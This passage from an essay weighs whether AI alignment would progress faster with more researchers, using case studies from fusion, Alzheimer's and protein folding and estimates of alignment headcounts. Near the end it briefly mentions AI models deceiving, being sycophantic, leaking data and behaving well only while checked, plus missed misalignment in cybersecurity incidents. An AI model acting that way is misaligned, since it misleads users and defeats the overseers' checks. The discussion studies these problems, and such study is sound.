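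Competition may also have mattered. In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome faster, and that same year the public project moved its deadline from 2005 to 2003.

The best candidates for a decisive step came before the project, when Frederick Sanger and others invented ways to read DNA and engineers automated them. The project left about 8% of the genome unread, mostly long repetitive stretches that its machines could not piece together. Dividing those stretches among more centres would not have helped. Another group of scientists completed them in 2022, using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA.

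### Controlled fusion

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. Physicists have been trying since the 1950s to get more energy from it than they put in, by holding extremely hot gas in a magnetic field or compressing a pellet of fuel with lasers. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a laser pulse of 2.05 megajoules. This was a scientific milestone, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, far more than the fusion released. Nobody has yet made the breakthrough needed to generate affordable electricity from fusion.

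The easiest explanation for fusion's pace is that its researchers learn slowly whether a design works. In 2006, seven partners signed the agreement to build ITER, a giant experimental reactor in France. A revised schedule from 2024 puts its first full experiments with fusion fuel in 2039. Thousands of people can share the work of building such a machine, but nobody can use its results to design the next one until it runs.

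Supporters of fusion often blame a lack of money instead. In 1976 American officials estimated how soon various budgets would lead to a working reactor, and spending soon fell below the minimum they thought would ever produce one. Larger budgets might still have failed, because the officials may have been too optimistic about the physics.

Private investors are now testing the claim about money. The fusion industry had just over 1,000 direct employees in 2021, 4,607 in 2025 and 5,606 in 2026, according to SolarQuarter (2026). Physics World's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026) gives a figure of more than 16,000, which apparently includes suppliers. In the year to July, 56 companies raised $4.48 billion, almost a third of the $14.24 billion raised over six years, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026).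 Physics World reports that about 70% of companies expect the first plant to deliver commercial electricity by the 2030s. The companies have an obvious reason to be hopeful in public, since the average one says it needs another $2.7 billion.

If several of the companies succeed on time, the shortage of money will look like a much better explanation of the earlier delays. But some of them also use stronger magnets, which allow smaller machines that take less time to build. Success would then be partly due to faster tests.

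We know even less about the number of people in public fusion research. Fusion for Energy, which manages the EU's contribution to ITER, compares five major players by funding, devices, publications and patents, but not by number of researchers (*F4E publishes the first Global Fusion Energy Trends report*, 2026).

### Alzheimer's disease

Between 2002 and 2012, 99.6% of candidate drugs for Alzheimer's disease failed, according to *Redirecting Alzheimer's disease therapeutics*. For years, most late-stage research followed the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that clumps of the protein amyloid beta start the disease, and changes in another protein, tau, follow and help kill brain cells.

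The amyloid hypothesis was reasonable to pursue because people with certain rare mutations produce too much amyloid beta, or a more harmful form of it, and get Alzheimer's disease unusually early. But *Artificial Intelligence for Natural Products Drug Discovery in Neurodegenerative Therapies* notes that these are less than 5% of cases, and that many older people have a lot of amyloid without any symptoms. Tau and the loss of brain cells match symptoms more closely.

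Two drugs that remove amyloid eventually succeeded in large trials. Leqembi slowed decline by 27% and Kisunla by 29%, though for Leqembi this was only 0.45 points on an 18-point scale. In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concluded in *Anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs show no clinically meaningful effect* that such drugs have either no effect or a trivial effect on cognitive decline. Its review covered 17 trials and 20,342 participants. Critics told Newsmax (*Alzheimer's Drugs Provide No Meaningful Benefit*, 2026) that the review had combined failed drugs with approved ones. This is a fair objection to the average, but it doesn't show that the approved drugs have a large benefit.

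The newest results, from a conference in November 2026, are mixed. BioSpace's *Biogen, AriBio lead the way in slowing cognitive decline in Alzheimer’s* (2026) covers four treatments:

| Treatment | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diranersen | Tau | 38% slower decline after two years at one dose; missed the trial's main goal |
| AR1001 | PDE5, an enzyme | 31% slower decline in 604 patients taking it on its own; no significant effect in all 1,535 |
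| PRI-002 | Amyloid | No significant effect |
| Spectris AD | Brain activity, through light and sound | Missed the trial's main goal; possible effect in mild cases |

Diranersen attracted the most attention. The 38% difference is 1.09 points, more than twice Leqembi's 0.45, but it is not statistically significant and comes from comparing 60 patients with 115 who first received a placebo. The two-year figures from Biogen (2026), the drug's maker, come from an extension of the trial in which everyone was due to receive the drug. The 60 patients were also on the dose with the best result, and higher doses did not work better, which makes it more plausible that the result was due to luck. A larger trial is needed to confirm it. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports a neurologist's view that the result would be encouraging if confirmed.

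One of two plausible explanations for the slow pace is that tests of whether a treatment works are slow and unreliable. A brain scan can show fairly soon that a drug has removed amyloid, but amyloid removal has been a poor predictor of whether patients benefit, and measuring the benefit itself takes 18 months or more. Prevention trials can take even longer. In BrightFocus Foundation's *Alzheimer's Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), the neurologist Jeffrey Cummings explains that results from one such trial are due in 2026 or 2027, depending on how soon enough participants develop mild impairment.

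The other explanation is that researchers crowded into one hypothesis and neglected better ones. If so, progress should improve now that they have spread out. UNLV's *Alzheimer's drug development pipeline shows impressive growth and diversity* reports that only 18% of the treatments being tested target amyloid, and ADDF's *Goodes Prize Recipient Dr. Jeff Cummings' 2026 Alzheimer's Drug Pipeline Report Signals* (2026) reports that 75% of trials now target something other than amyloid or tau. The November results do not show a clear improvement yet, which slightly favours the explanation based on checking. But many of the alternatives reached large trials only recently.

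### Protein-structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. By the early 1970s biologists had good evidence that the order of the amino acids is usually enough to determine the shape, but nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the order. Measuring a shape in the laboratory could take months or years.

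In 1994 the biologist John Moult and his colleagues started CASP, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins, held every two years. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published, so teams can't adjust their methods to fit the answers. Teams submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

The best teams scored about 40 out of 100 on the hardest proteins in 2016. AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind, scored nearly 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version scored 87 in 2020. The 2021 paper describing the redesigned version has 34 authors.

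Far more people made their success possible. Since 1971 laboratories around the world had put the protein shapes they measured into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, and AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 of them. At a commonly quoted $100,000 each, measuring these shapes again would cost about $17 billion, more than five times as much as the Human Genome Project. Most of the people who measured them wanted to understand a particular protein and were not working on prediction. AlphaFold also relied on a pattern that other researchers had learned to use, that amino acids which touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution.

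Having good ways to check results helped a small team succeed a lot. DeepMind could test each change to its program against known protein shapes, and other scientists accepted the result quickly because CASP had scored it blind. But CASP had been scoring predictions this way for more than two decades without anyone coming close to a solution, so checking can't explain why success came in 2020.

The growth of the archive and rapid advances in neural networks explain the date better. The work of David Baker's university group supports this view. Within eight months of AlphaFold's success, the group had a program nearly as accurate that used much less computing power. Baker's group knew by then that a solution was possible and had seen an outline of how AlphaFold worked, but someone else would probably have solved the problem within a few years if DeepMind had never tried.

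### The trouble with choosing cases in hindsight

We remember Wiles because he succeeded. In 1908 a German foundation offered a large prize for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and received 621 attempts in the first year, all wrong. Most came from amateurs, so they are weak evidence of what professional mathematicians could have done. But they show how many small efforts a comparison like this one can miss. Large programmes that fail are easier to remember because they leave behind budget records and buildings.

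This bias can make either kind of effort look better than it was. Suppose 100 people each work alone on a different hard problem, with a 2% chance of success, and ten programmes, each with 1,000 people, work on other hard problems, with a 30% chance each. We should expect two successes from the individuals and three from the programmes. Someone who read only about the successes might conclude that size hardly matters. They would have to count the failures too to see that a programme was 15 times as likely to solve its problem, and that the individuals solved far more problems per person (two per 100 people, compared with three per 10,000).

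The features in the table also come from people who know what happened with each problem. Fermat's Last Theorem looks ready for a solution in 1986 because we know that Wiles found one, but experts at the time thought otherwise. The physicist Homi Bhabha made the opposite error in 1955, when he predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. A fair comparison would need ratings, made before anyone knew the outcome, of each problem's solution space and tests, and nobody made such ratings for these six.

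Even if the ratings were perfect, six problems would be too few to separate the effects of five features. The problems also differ in ways that the table leaves out, such as secrecy, money and the pressure of war. The explanations above are therefore plausible readings of history, and a different set of six problems might support different ones.

### Which generalisations survive

One or two people took the decisive step on Fermat's Last Theorem, and a few dozen did on protein structure. The claim that breakthroughs take thousands of scientists is false if it counts only these people. It is closer to the truth if it counts everyone whose work they relied on, but most of those people were working on something else. The protein archive is a good argument for funding biology in general, but a poor one for hiring thousands of people in 1994 to work directly on prediction.

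Small groups solved hard problems in the same two cases, but those cases don't show how often small groups fail. A small group could not have built the Manhattan Project's plants or afforded the Human Genome Project's sequencing. The small groups that succeeded had good tools or data from others, and other people could check their results within months.

Across all six cases, large numbers of people helped most when someone could already tell them what to do, as with enriching uranium and reading DNA. When the next step depended on a slow experiment, as in fusion and Alzheimer's research, extra people could build more machines or run more trials at once, but they could not make any one result arrive much sooner.

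The cases are least informative about what happens when many researchers join a problem before anyone has a workable method. The Manhattan Project and the Human Genome Project expanded only after the basic science was in place, and Wiles and DeepMind never needed a large team. Alzheimer's research is the closest example because it grew large without a reliable way to find treatments. But many of its researchers pursued the same hypothesis, so it can't show what the same number of people would have achieved by pursuing different ones from the start.

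## How many people work on AI alignment

Alignment has better headcounts than most of the six problems compared above, partly because people who think the field is too small have counted it repeatedly. Most cover AI safety, which includes alignment, preventing misuse, testing what models can do and advising governments. The counts range from a few dozen people to well over a thousand, mainly because they use different definitions.

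### Counting organisations

In 2022 Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 full-time equivalents (FTE) worked on technical AI safety research and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025 he put the numbers at about 600 and 500.

He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. He then looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many FTE worked on safety at each. His 2025 list of technical organisations has 70 entries. Those still active had about 620 FTE in total, including 50 at the UK government's AI Security Institute, 40 at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind.

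An exponential curve fitted to his data for 2010 to 2025 rises by 21% a year. Actual growth was probably faster, because he assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, which overstates the early numbers. For example, his data include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year it opened. His curve has about 50 people in the whole field in 2015, but a commenter who was around at the time remembered 30 at most. The rise from 300 to 600 in three years is 26% a year, though some of that came from adding organisations that the 2022 list had missed.

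Commenters found errors in both directions, but most of their corrections would raise McAleese's total. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI counted 18 FTE there instead of 10, another commenter put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and many Chinese groups were missing. Other corrections would lower the total. McAleese had listed Apart Research twice, with 10 FTE in one entry and 40 in the other. He had also credited a Cambridge research centre with 25 non-technical FTE, but someone who works there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant.

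The largest omission is probably university researchers who work on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation. Conference papers give some idea of how many there are. One project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It found 9 AI safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder.

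If the same proportion holds for all 999 papers, about 840 came from people whom a list like McAleese's would mostly miss. If each paper took one researcher-year, which is only a guess, those people would outnumber everyone on his technical list. However, some of them study narrow problems, such as how small changes to an image fool a classifier, and may not think of their work as AI safety.

### Staff inside the companies

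The companies that build the most capable models don't publish the size of their safety teams, so Olson (2026) asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, to estimate it for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Glass.ai used LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. According to Mint's version of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, it found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, which together had more than 11,000 employees.

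Glass.ai counted generously, including people who keep the systems secure, people who try to stop chatbots from worsening users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts and even participants in bug bounties, who earn rewards for reporting flaws. All the companies except xAI, which didn't reply, still called the estimate too low. Anthropic said the figure of 119 for its staff "materially understates" the number whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety work is spread across its main teams. Anthropic would not give its own number, so nobody outside the company can check its claim.

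McAleese listed 85 technical FTE at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, and did not include xAI. Replacing those 85 with Glass.ai's 373 would raise his total from 620 to about 900. Six months of growth explains part of the difference, but most of it probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition.

Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that about 100 full-time researchers were thinking seriously about catastrophic risks from AI in 2018, when OpenAI released GPT-1, and six times as many by 2025. The 2025 figure may be McAleese's, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

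### What counts as alignment work

In *PSA: Almost nobody is working on alignment* (12 June 2026), Nguyen and Barnett argued that people greatly overestimate how much of the AI safety community works on alignment. By alignment they meant the alignment of superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than people. They could name only the Alignment Research Center (ARC), scattered academics and independent researchers, and probably a new organisation called Sequent. They later added parts of Google DeepMind.

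One reply put the number doing direct alignment work at "probably a few hundred people", which is fewer than outsiders might think but far from almost nobody. Another commenter attributes this reply to Paul Christiano, whose ideas ARC was founded to pursue. The attribution is probably right, since the author of the reply seems to be the person who, elsewhere in the discussion, quotes Christiano's 2016 essay on alignment as their own. The two sides classify the main kinds of work roughly as follows:

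| Kind of work | *PSA* | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Theory meant to work however capable AI becomes | Counts | Counts |
| Interpretability, or working out how a model produces its answers | Only ARC's version is listed | Counts |
| Training current models to behave well | Indirect, though some may help | Counts, even if the methods may not scale indefinitely |
| Studying how models become misaligned | Perhaps counts in part | Counts, though separating it from building aligned systems is reasonable |
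| Evaluating capabilities, assessing risks, policy | Indirect | Not mentioned |

The disagreement is partly about whether methods for aligning today's models will also work on much more capable ones. If they will, people who make current models more honest are already working on the main problem. If the methods depend on the model being weaker than the people checking it, those researchers are working on a different problem. Christiano has since estimated a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Someone who put the chance at 90% could reasonably count far fewer people as working on alignment.

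The narrow definition is also hard to apply consistently. *PSA* lists Google DeepMind's work on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge their claims more easily. A critic pointed out that debate is not designed to work for arbitrarily capable AI either, and saw no reason to include it but exclude comparable work. Others named organisations missing from the list, including CORAL, which works on mathematical theory.

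Nguyen and Barnett later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and changed it to say that almost nobody is "directly" working on superintelligent alignment. They accepted that much, perhaps all, of the other safety work has the same ultimate aim, and said they had no strong opinion about exactly which work counts as direct. They did not claim the community had made a mistake, and neither works on alignment.

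Their narrower claim is largely right. In McAleese's 2025 list, the active organisations devoted to theory had 12 FTE, or about 2% of the technical total. The original title was misleading, because most people who use the word "alignment" would apply it to much of the work in the other rows.

### Comparisons with AI capabilities

People often express the size of the field as a ratio to the number of people making AI more capable. The ratio depends heavily on what they compare:

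| Comparison | Safety | Everything else | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers worldwide, a guess from 2023 | 300 | 100,000 | 1 to 333 |
| AI research papers, on a broad definition of safety | 2% | 98% | 1 to 49 |
| Staff of four AI companies, March 2026 | 373 | at least 10,600 | 1 to 28 |
| Papers at two conferences, 2026 | 999 | 10,980 | 1 to 11 |

The guess of 100,000 started from the 30,000 people who attended one machine-learning conference in 2021. The 2% figure comes from a Georgetown University study covered in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The study found about 30,000 safety papers over five years, using a definition of safety that went beyond existential risks. The conference project used a narrower definition and classed 66 of 11,044 papers (0.6%) from 2019 to 2021 as safety.

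The staff figures come closest to a direct comparison of people, but the 10,600 includes all employees of the four companies, such as lawyers and salespeople. The number who do capabilities research is smaller, and the companies do not publish it.

Much alignment work is also ordinary machine learning, so many people could be counted in either column. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it partly as an alignment method, and it helped turn language models into commercial products. If 500 of the companies' other employees do work like this, moving them to the safety column changes the ratio from 1:28 to about 1:12.

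The researchers at Safe Superintelligence could all count as safety staff or all as capabilities staff. The company, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, says it has one product, a safe superintelligence. According to Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, it intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them.

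### Do AI agents count?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were running at once on its most-used internal platform for research and engineering. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself. If all 30,000 ran around the clock, they would work as many hours as 126,000 people working 40 hours a week (126,000 FTE), which is more than ten times the entire staff of the four companies.

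That result is absurd because the number of agents running at once measures activity, not research. One person can start a hundred agents to try a hundred versions of the same idea. Splitting one agent's job between ten multiplies the count by ten, even if the result is the same. The platform also handles engineering and other kinds of research, so the figure does not show how many agents work on alignment.

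It would be fairer to convert the agents to FTE by estimating how long people would have taken to do the same work, counting only the work that someone used. Suppose 5% of the agents work on alignment, each does an hour's worth of human work per day, and people discard half of it. With an eight-hour working day, the agents add about 94 FTE. If 20% work on alignment and each does a full day's useful work, they add 6,000. Nobody outside Anthropic, and perhaps nobody inside it, has the data to choose between these numbers.

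For now it seems best to report AI agents separately from people. Current models can write code for alignment experiments when a person describes the task and supervises, but that mostly makes existing researchers more productive. The case for counting AI systems as researchers would be much stronger if they could choose and carry out their own alignment research. OpenAI's former Superalignment team set out in 2023 to build such a system, which it called a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher".

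### A rough range

McAleese estimated that the field had 620 technical FTE in 2025. Another year of 21% growth would bring that to about 750 in 2026. If he missed half the field, as the conference papers suggest he might have, the 2026 figure would be about 1,500.

A headcount would be considerably higher than either figure, because many people work on safety only briefly. By one review's estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete a technical fellowship in 2026. Adding all of them would bring the headcount to roughly 3,000 to 4,000, though some are probably already counted in those figures.

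The number of researcher-years spent so far depends on how fast the field has grown. If a field grows by a constant fraction g each year, its total effort so far is (1 + g)/g times the current year's effort. McAleese's growth rate of 21% gives a multiple of about 5.8, and the 29% rate implied by a sixfold rise between 2018 and 2025 gives about 4.4. The low estimate for technical safety is therefore 750 × 4.4, or about 3,300 researcher-years, and the high estimate is 1,500 × 5.8, or about 8,700.

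| Definition | FTE in 2026 | Researcher-years so far |
|---|---|---|
| All technical AI safety | 750–1,500 | 3,300–8,700 |
| Direct alignment work | 200–500 | 900–2,900 |
| Theory organisations only | about 12 (2025) | about 300 |

The middle row is based on the assumptions that "a few hundred people" means 200 to 500, that they work full time and that their number grew as fast as the rest of the field. The bottom row uses McAleese's staff numbers and founding dates. About 240 of its 300 researcher-years come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he counts as 10 FTE from 2000 to 2024. The institute has since moved mostly into advocacy and now has only a very small alignment research team, so this part of the field has probably shrunk while the rest has grown.

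## Whether alignment would yield to more researchers

People who want AI alignment to become a much larger field usually argue as follows:

- Few people have worked on alignment, and most of them started recently.
- Comparable problems took thousands of scientists several decades.
- The lack of a solution is therefore weak evidence that alignment is unusually hard.
- More people would try more approaches, which would make it more likely that one of them works.

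Supporters were already making this argument when they counted about 150 people working full time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier. They wanted tens of thousands working on the problem for several decades.

### Few people have tried

By the rough estimates above, direct alignment work has taken between 900 and 2,900 researcher-years so far. At its present size, the field would double that total in about five years. Doubling the total for a famous old problem could take a generation and, under logarithmic returns, would add roughly the same chance of success. A researcher-year should therefore achieve more in alignment, unless people have avoided the problem because they can see that it is hopeless.

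Some alignment researchers believe that nearly all current alignment work is useless. Supporters reply that research often feels hopeless until shortly before it succeeds. Wilbur Wright thought in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. But an example chosen in hindsight is weak evidence of how often despair is mistaken. The pessimists can also name an obstacle, which is that nobody knows how to safely test a method on a system more capable than the people testing it.

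Alignment may also be less neglected than the number of alignment researchers suggests, because economists have long studied how to make employees act in their employers' interests, and computer scientists have tried to make software do what its users want.

### Comparable problems

Supporters say that for every scientist who makes an important breakthrough, thousands of others spend decades without making one. Judging by Fermat's Last Theorem and protein structure, this is true only if they count everyone whose tools and data the successful researchers used. Alignment researchers also use neural networks, software and chips that other people developed, so supporters who count such contributors for other problems must count them for alignment too.

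Slow progress is weak evidence that alignment is difficult. Suppose solving it takes either 10,000 researcher-years or a million. Nobody would expect a solution after 3,000 in either case, so we cannot infer from the failure so far which figure is right, or that a solution is within reach.

The supporters' comparison, ten thousand people working for thirty years, amounts to 300,000 researcher-years. At recent growth rates, the technical AI safety field would take about 18 more years to reach that total. Anyone who expects AI to surpass people much sooner than that has to hope that alignment is easier than the comparison suggests, or that AI will do much of the work.

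### Do newcomers bring new approaches?

Researchers can pursue different approaches in parallel, so doubling the number of approaches can greatly improve a field's chances of success. It is less clear that doubling the number of people doubles the number of approaches. Supporters point to the many research groups that have appeared as the field has grown. Critics reply that almost all of these groups took up agendas that were already at least five years old. Newcomers may defer too much to established researchers, or may find it easier to join an agenda than to invent one.

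Wentworth, who made the median-researcher argument, offers another explanation in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He imagines two newcomers. One works on how to get a model to reveal what it knows, correctly concludes that she has no idea how to do it, and moves into policy. The other works on debate between AI systems, gets some small results, and keeps his funding. Over time, he argues, the field fills up with people working on problems that produce results, whether or not those problems matter.

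Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year half of the first group leave but only a tenth of the second. After three years, about six people remain on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones. Most of the field then works on easy problems, but doubling the intake would still double the number working on hard ones, from about six to twelve. Wentworth's selection effect is therefore a better argument for funding people who have no results yet than for recruiting fewer newcomers.

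Wentworth also thinks that most recruits are not able enough. He believes progress on the hardest parts of alignment takes roughly the skills of a physicist with a doctorate, while the field has mostly recruited ordinary science students through university clubs. According to a critical review of the essay, he is wrong about the technical background of people in one leading training programme, and much of what he condemns is a sensible choice of problems that people can solve. Wentworth mostly assumes that the easy problems are the wrong ones, so his essay offers little to persuade readers who doubt this.

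### The case for small groups

The critics' fullest reply to the supporters is that the number of researchers hardly matters. They argue that a company with a difficult technical problem chooses its best people and gives them plenty of support, rather than putting 10,000 employees on it. On hard problems, they say, twenty people often achieve more than thousands.

Critics add that newcomers make the best researchers less productive. Many of the people most likely to make progress on alignment spend their time helping new arrivals, and the critics report that leading researchers often complain of being surrounded by people who know less and less about the problem. How serious this is depends on how long the newcomers stay. Suppose a recruit takes up a fifth of an expert's time for one year and is a tenth as productive as the expert. A recruit who stays for ten years will do five times as much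 work as the expert lost, but one who leaves after a year will make up only half of it. Many people work on AI safety only for the length of a fellowship, so the complaint is reasonable.

Critics also expect a large field to pursue the wrong targets, because ten thousand people who joined today would start from confused ideas about alignment and would need some way to show progress. They compare these newcomers to cognitive psychologists, who worked so hard to get statistically significant results that, on this view, the whole field produced less insight than Daniel Kahneman did while he was active. That is surely an exaggeration, since Kahneman built on other psychologists' work, but the replication crisis showed that thousands of trained people can spend years pursuing a poor measure of success.

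The reply's last point is that large groups conform. One reckless member can damage everyone's reputation, so people discourage each other from taking risks. In the Covid-19 pandemic, more countries and scientists could have tried something unusual than in any earlier pandemic, yet most governments adopted similar policies. None sped up the first vaccines with human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. Critics say the construction industry is similarly cautious, and that it has grown but tries fewer new methods than it did forty years ago.

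### Many groups instead of one

Supporters answer that 10,000 researchers could work in hundreds of separate groups, with some people working alone, so nobody would have to deal with more colleagues than they do now. Few people think that having more startups makes a country less inventive. A larger field might even make it easier to find people with similar interests.

The critics respond that separate groups can still think alike, as governments did in the pandemic. Alignment researchers mostly want to belong to one community, and newcomers depend on its established members for guidance. Startups also have a rough but useful measure of success in whether they make money. Alignment has no similar measure, so its groups are more likely to copy whatever their funders and colleagues admire. The critics accept that a field could be organised to grow, but they do not think alignment has managed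 it.

The pandemic is only a moderately good comparison. Governments had much of the same evidence, so some would have chosen similar policies even without pressure to conform, and Sweden avoided a lockdown despite that pressure. But the critics are right that counting organisations isn't enough. If the same few people decide what gets funded, a hundred groups may try no more approaches than ten.

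A British funding programme is trying to widen the choice of research areas. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* describes a fund of more than £15 million from governments, companies, venture capitalists and philanthropists, and deliberately concentrates on areas that its organisers think the AI safety community underrates. The UK government announced first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The AI Security Institute, which runs the programme, says it also offers each project an alignment expert to discuss ideas with. If each project took up a tenth of an expert's time, the 60 would need six full-time experts. That is manageable, but 6,000 projects would need 600, which is probably more than the whole field of direct alignment work has.

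### Work that needs decades

Some alignment researchers think that many people could share most of the work, but that the most important part would take a long time however many people worked on it. In an illustration of their view, alignment takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can do 900 of these by working in parallel on five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years, and adding people cannot shorten them.

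Forty people could finish all of this in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the parallel work. Four thousand people would take just as long, because adding people doesn't shorten the long pieces. Even if only one researcher-year in twenty of the parallel work was useful, about 720 people could finish it in the same 25 years.

The illustration also shows how extra research could do harm. If AI more capable than people is 26 years away, the field has just enough time to finish. If some of the field's research brings that date forward by two years, the field would not finish in time, even if the same research completed all the parallel work.

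People who hold this view expect the slowest parts of the work to be theoretical, such as finding the right concepts to describe what a mind is aiming at. They point out that Einstein spent years on general relativity, and that fields often have to develop around slightly wrong concepts before a new generation, trained in those concepts, can replace them with better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, adding many researchers in the last five years before very capable AI will not help much. Observing how current models behave is much easier to divide among many researchers.

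This argument would be easier to assess if someone could say what the 25-year pieces are. The historical examples come from mathematics and physics, but engineers have often worked much faster when governments gave them more people and money. AI might also shorten serial work that is only thinking. A system that thought fifty times as fast as a person could do 25 years of thinking in six months, but people would need some reason to trust its conclusions while alignment was still unsolved.

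Different people can still spend those years on different conceptual approaches, so the argument for serial time mainly supports starting early and protecting researchers from short deadlines. By itself, it doesn't justify keeping the field small.

### A field that has not agreed on its problem

Alignment is also pre-paradigmatic, meaning its researchers have not agreed on what the problem is or what would count as a solution. Thousands of volunteers could write Wikipedia because they could all recognise a useful edit. Alignment researchers often disagree about whether each other's work is relevant, so a manager who hired a thousand more would not know what to ask them to do.

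One response is to divide the problem into parts that people can agree on. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes how Pfau's team at the AI Security Institute starts from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. The team breaks the argument into smaller claims, which different people work on in parallel using mathematical proofs and experiments. The institute plans to map out problems this way and then direct researchers in universities and companies towards them.

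Finding a good way to divide a problem can greatly increase the number of people a field can use. Epoch AI argues that research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the supply of labour or the means of dividing, coordinating and combining people's work. If alignment lacks those means, a few people who find a good way to divide the problem could contribute more than a thousand who wait to be given tasks.

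But dividing up a problem can leave out the hardest part. In the 2010s some researchers hoped to build a capable and safe AI system from many copies of a weaker system that safely imitates people. *What just happened?*, a critical history of the field, agrees with an earlier objection that the hard part lies in how the copies interact. A team could make every copy safe and still not know whether the whole system was safe.

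Without an agreed problem, researchers can't share out one plan, but they can try several, and they have reason to because nobody knows which description of the problem is right. The critics' complaint that newcomers mostly join old agendas is more damaging than the lack of a paradigm, because it suggests that the field isn't getting the main benefit extra people could bring.

### What is unusual about alignment

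If alignment had more untried approaches than other unsolved problems, that would be a good reason to expect more from new researchers. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* invites grant applications from people in many fields who may never have considered alignment, as well as from those just beginning to explore it. Some of them probably know useful methods that alignment researchers have never heard of, as happened with the unit distance problem. But some approaches remain untried because nobody can think of a first step.

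What researchers study also keeps changing. Much early alignment theory concerned idealised agents that maximise a single goal, while most current work concerns language models. Newcomers therefore have less old work to catch up on than they would in number theory, and past failures may be little guide to which methods will work on new systems. But successful results also go out of date. If 500 researchers work on alignment and a fifth of what they know becomes obsolete each year, their useful knowledge can never exceed five years of their combined work. Doubling the number of researchers would double that limit, which is one of the better arguments for a large field.

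Newcomers can start quickly on some kinds of alignment work. They can download a small language model, train it on a single graphics processor and measure the result with a public test. Starting is easiest where good tests already exist, and much harder on the theoretical problems that Wentworth has in mind.

The overlap with machine learning has larger advantages and larger drawbacks. Tens of thousands of engineers already have relevant skills, and most recent safety papers seem to come from people outside the known safety organisations. But the same skills also make AI more capable. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in making it so. At OpenAI they developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, and some joined the WebGPT project partly because a model that could look things up might be more honest. According to *What just happened?*, WebGPT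 led directly to ChatGPT, which brought billions of dollars into AI. Defenders of this work think ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it in other ways. If they are wrong, adding people to this kind of alignment research also leaves less time for other alignment research.

The most important difference is that nobody can safely test an alignment method on an AI system that can outwit the people in charge of it. If the method fails, they may not get another chance, whereas mathematicians can correct a mistake in a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Researchers therefore have to test their methods on weaker systems and hope the results carry over. A company can also sell a useful AI product without having solved alignment, so commercial failure will not necessarily reveal the problem in time.

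Even tests on current systems miss serious failures. After a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour involved. Most engineering improves by learning from failures in this way, and if AI becomes more capable gradually, developers will learn something from each generation of models about the problems to expect in the next. But a more capable model might behave well only while people can check it.

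### Problems that researchers can score

Alignment problems differ a great deal in whether anyone can measure progress on them:

| Researchers can score this now | No accepted way to score this |
|---|---|
| Whether a small model lies under pressure in a public test | Whether a very capable model lies when nobody could find out |
| Whether a model resists known ways of tricking it | Whether it has a failure that nobody has seen before |
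| Whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one on questions with known answers | Whether people can supervise a model on questions they cannot answer |

The boundary between conceptual and measurable problems can move. The AI Security Institute's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* aims to turn conceptual problems, such as how to supervise work that people lack the expertise or time to judge, into measurable tasks. Some direct evidence now exists about what extra labour achieves on problems where progress can already be scored.

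*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested whether AI agents could correct ten alignment failures, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a way to train a small language model, trained it for about half an hour and received a score. They could see each other's results but could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

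The score measured how far the training closed the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one. Going from 60% to 80%, for example, would close half the gap. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results so that a method got no credit if it left even one test unimproved.

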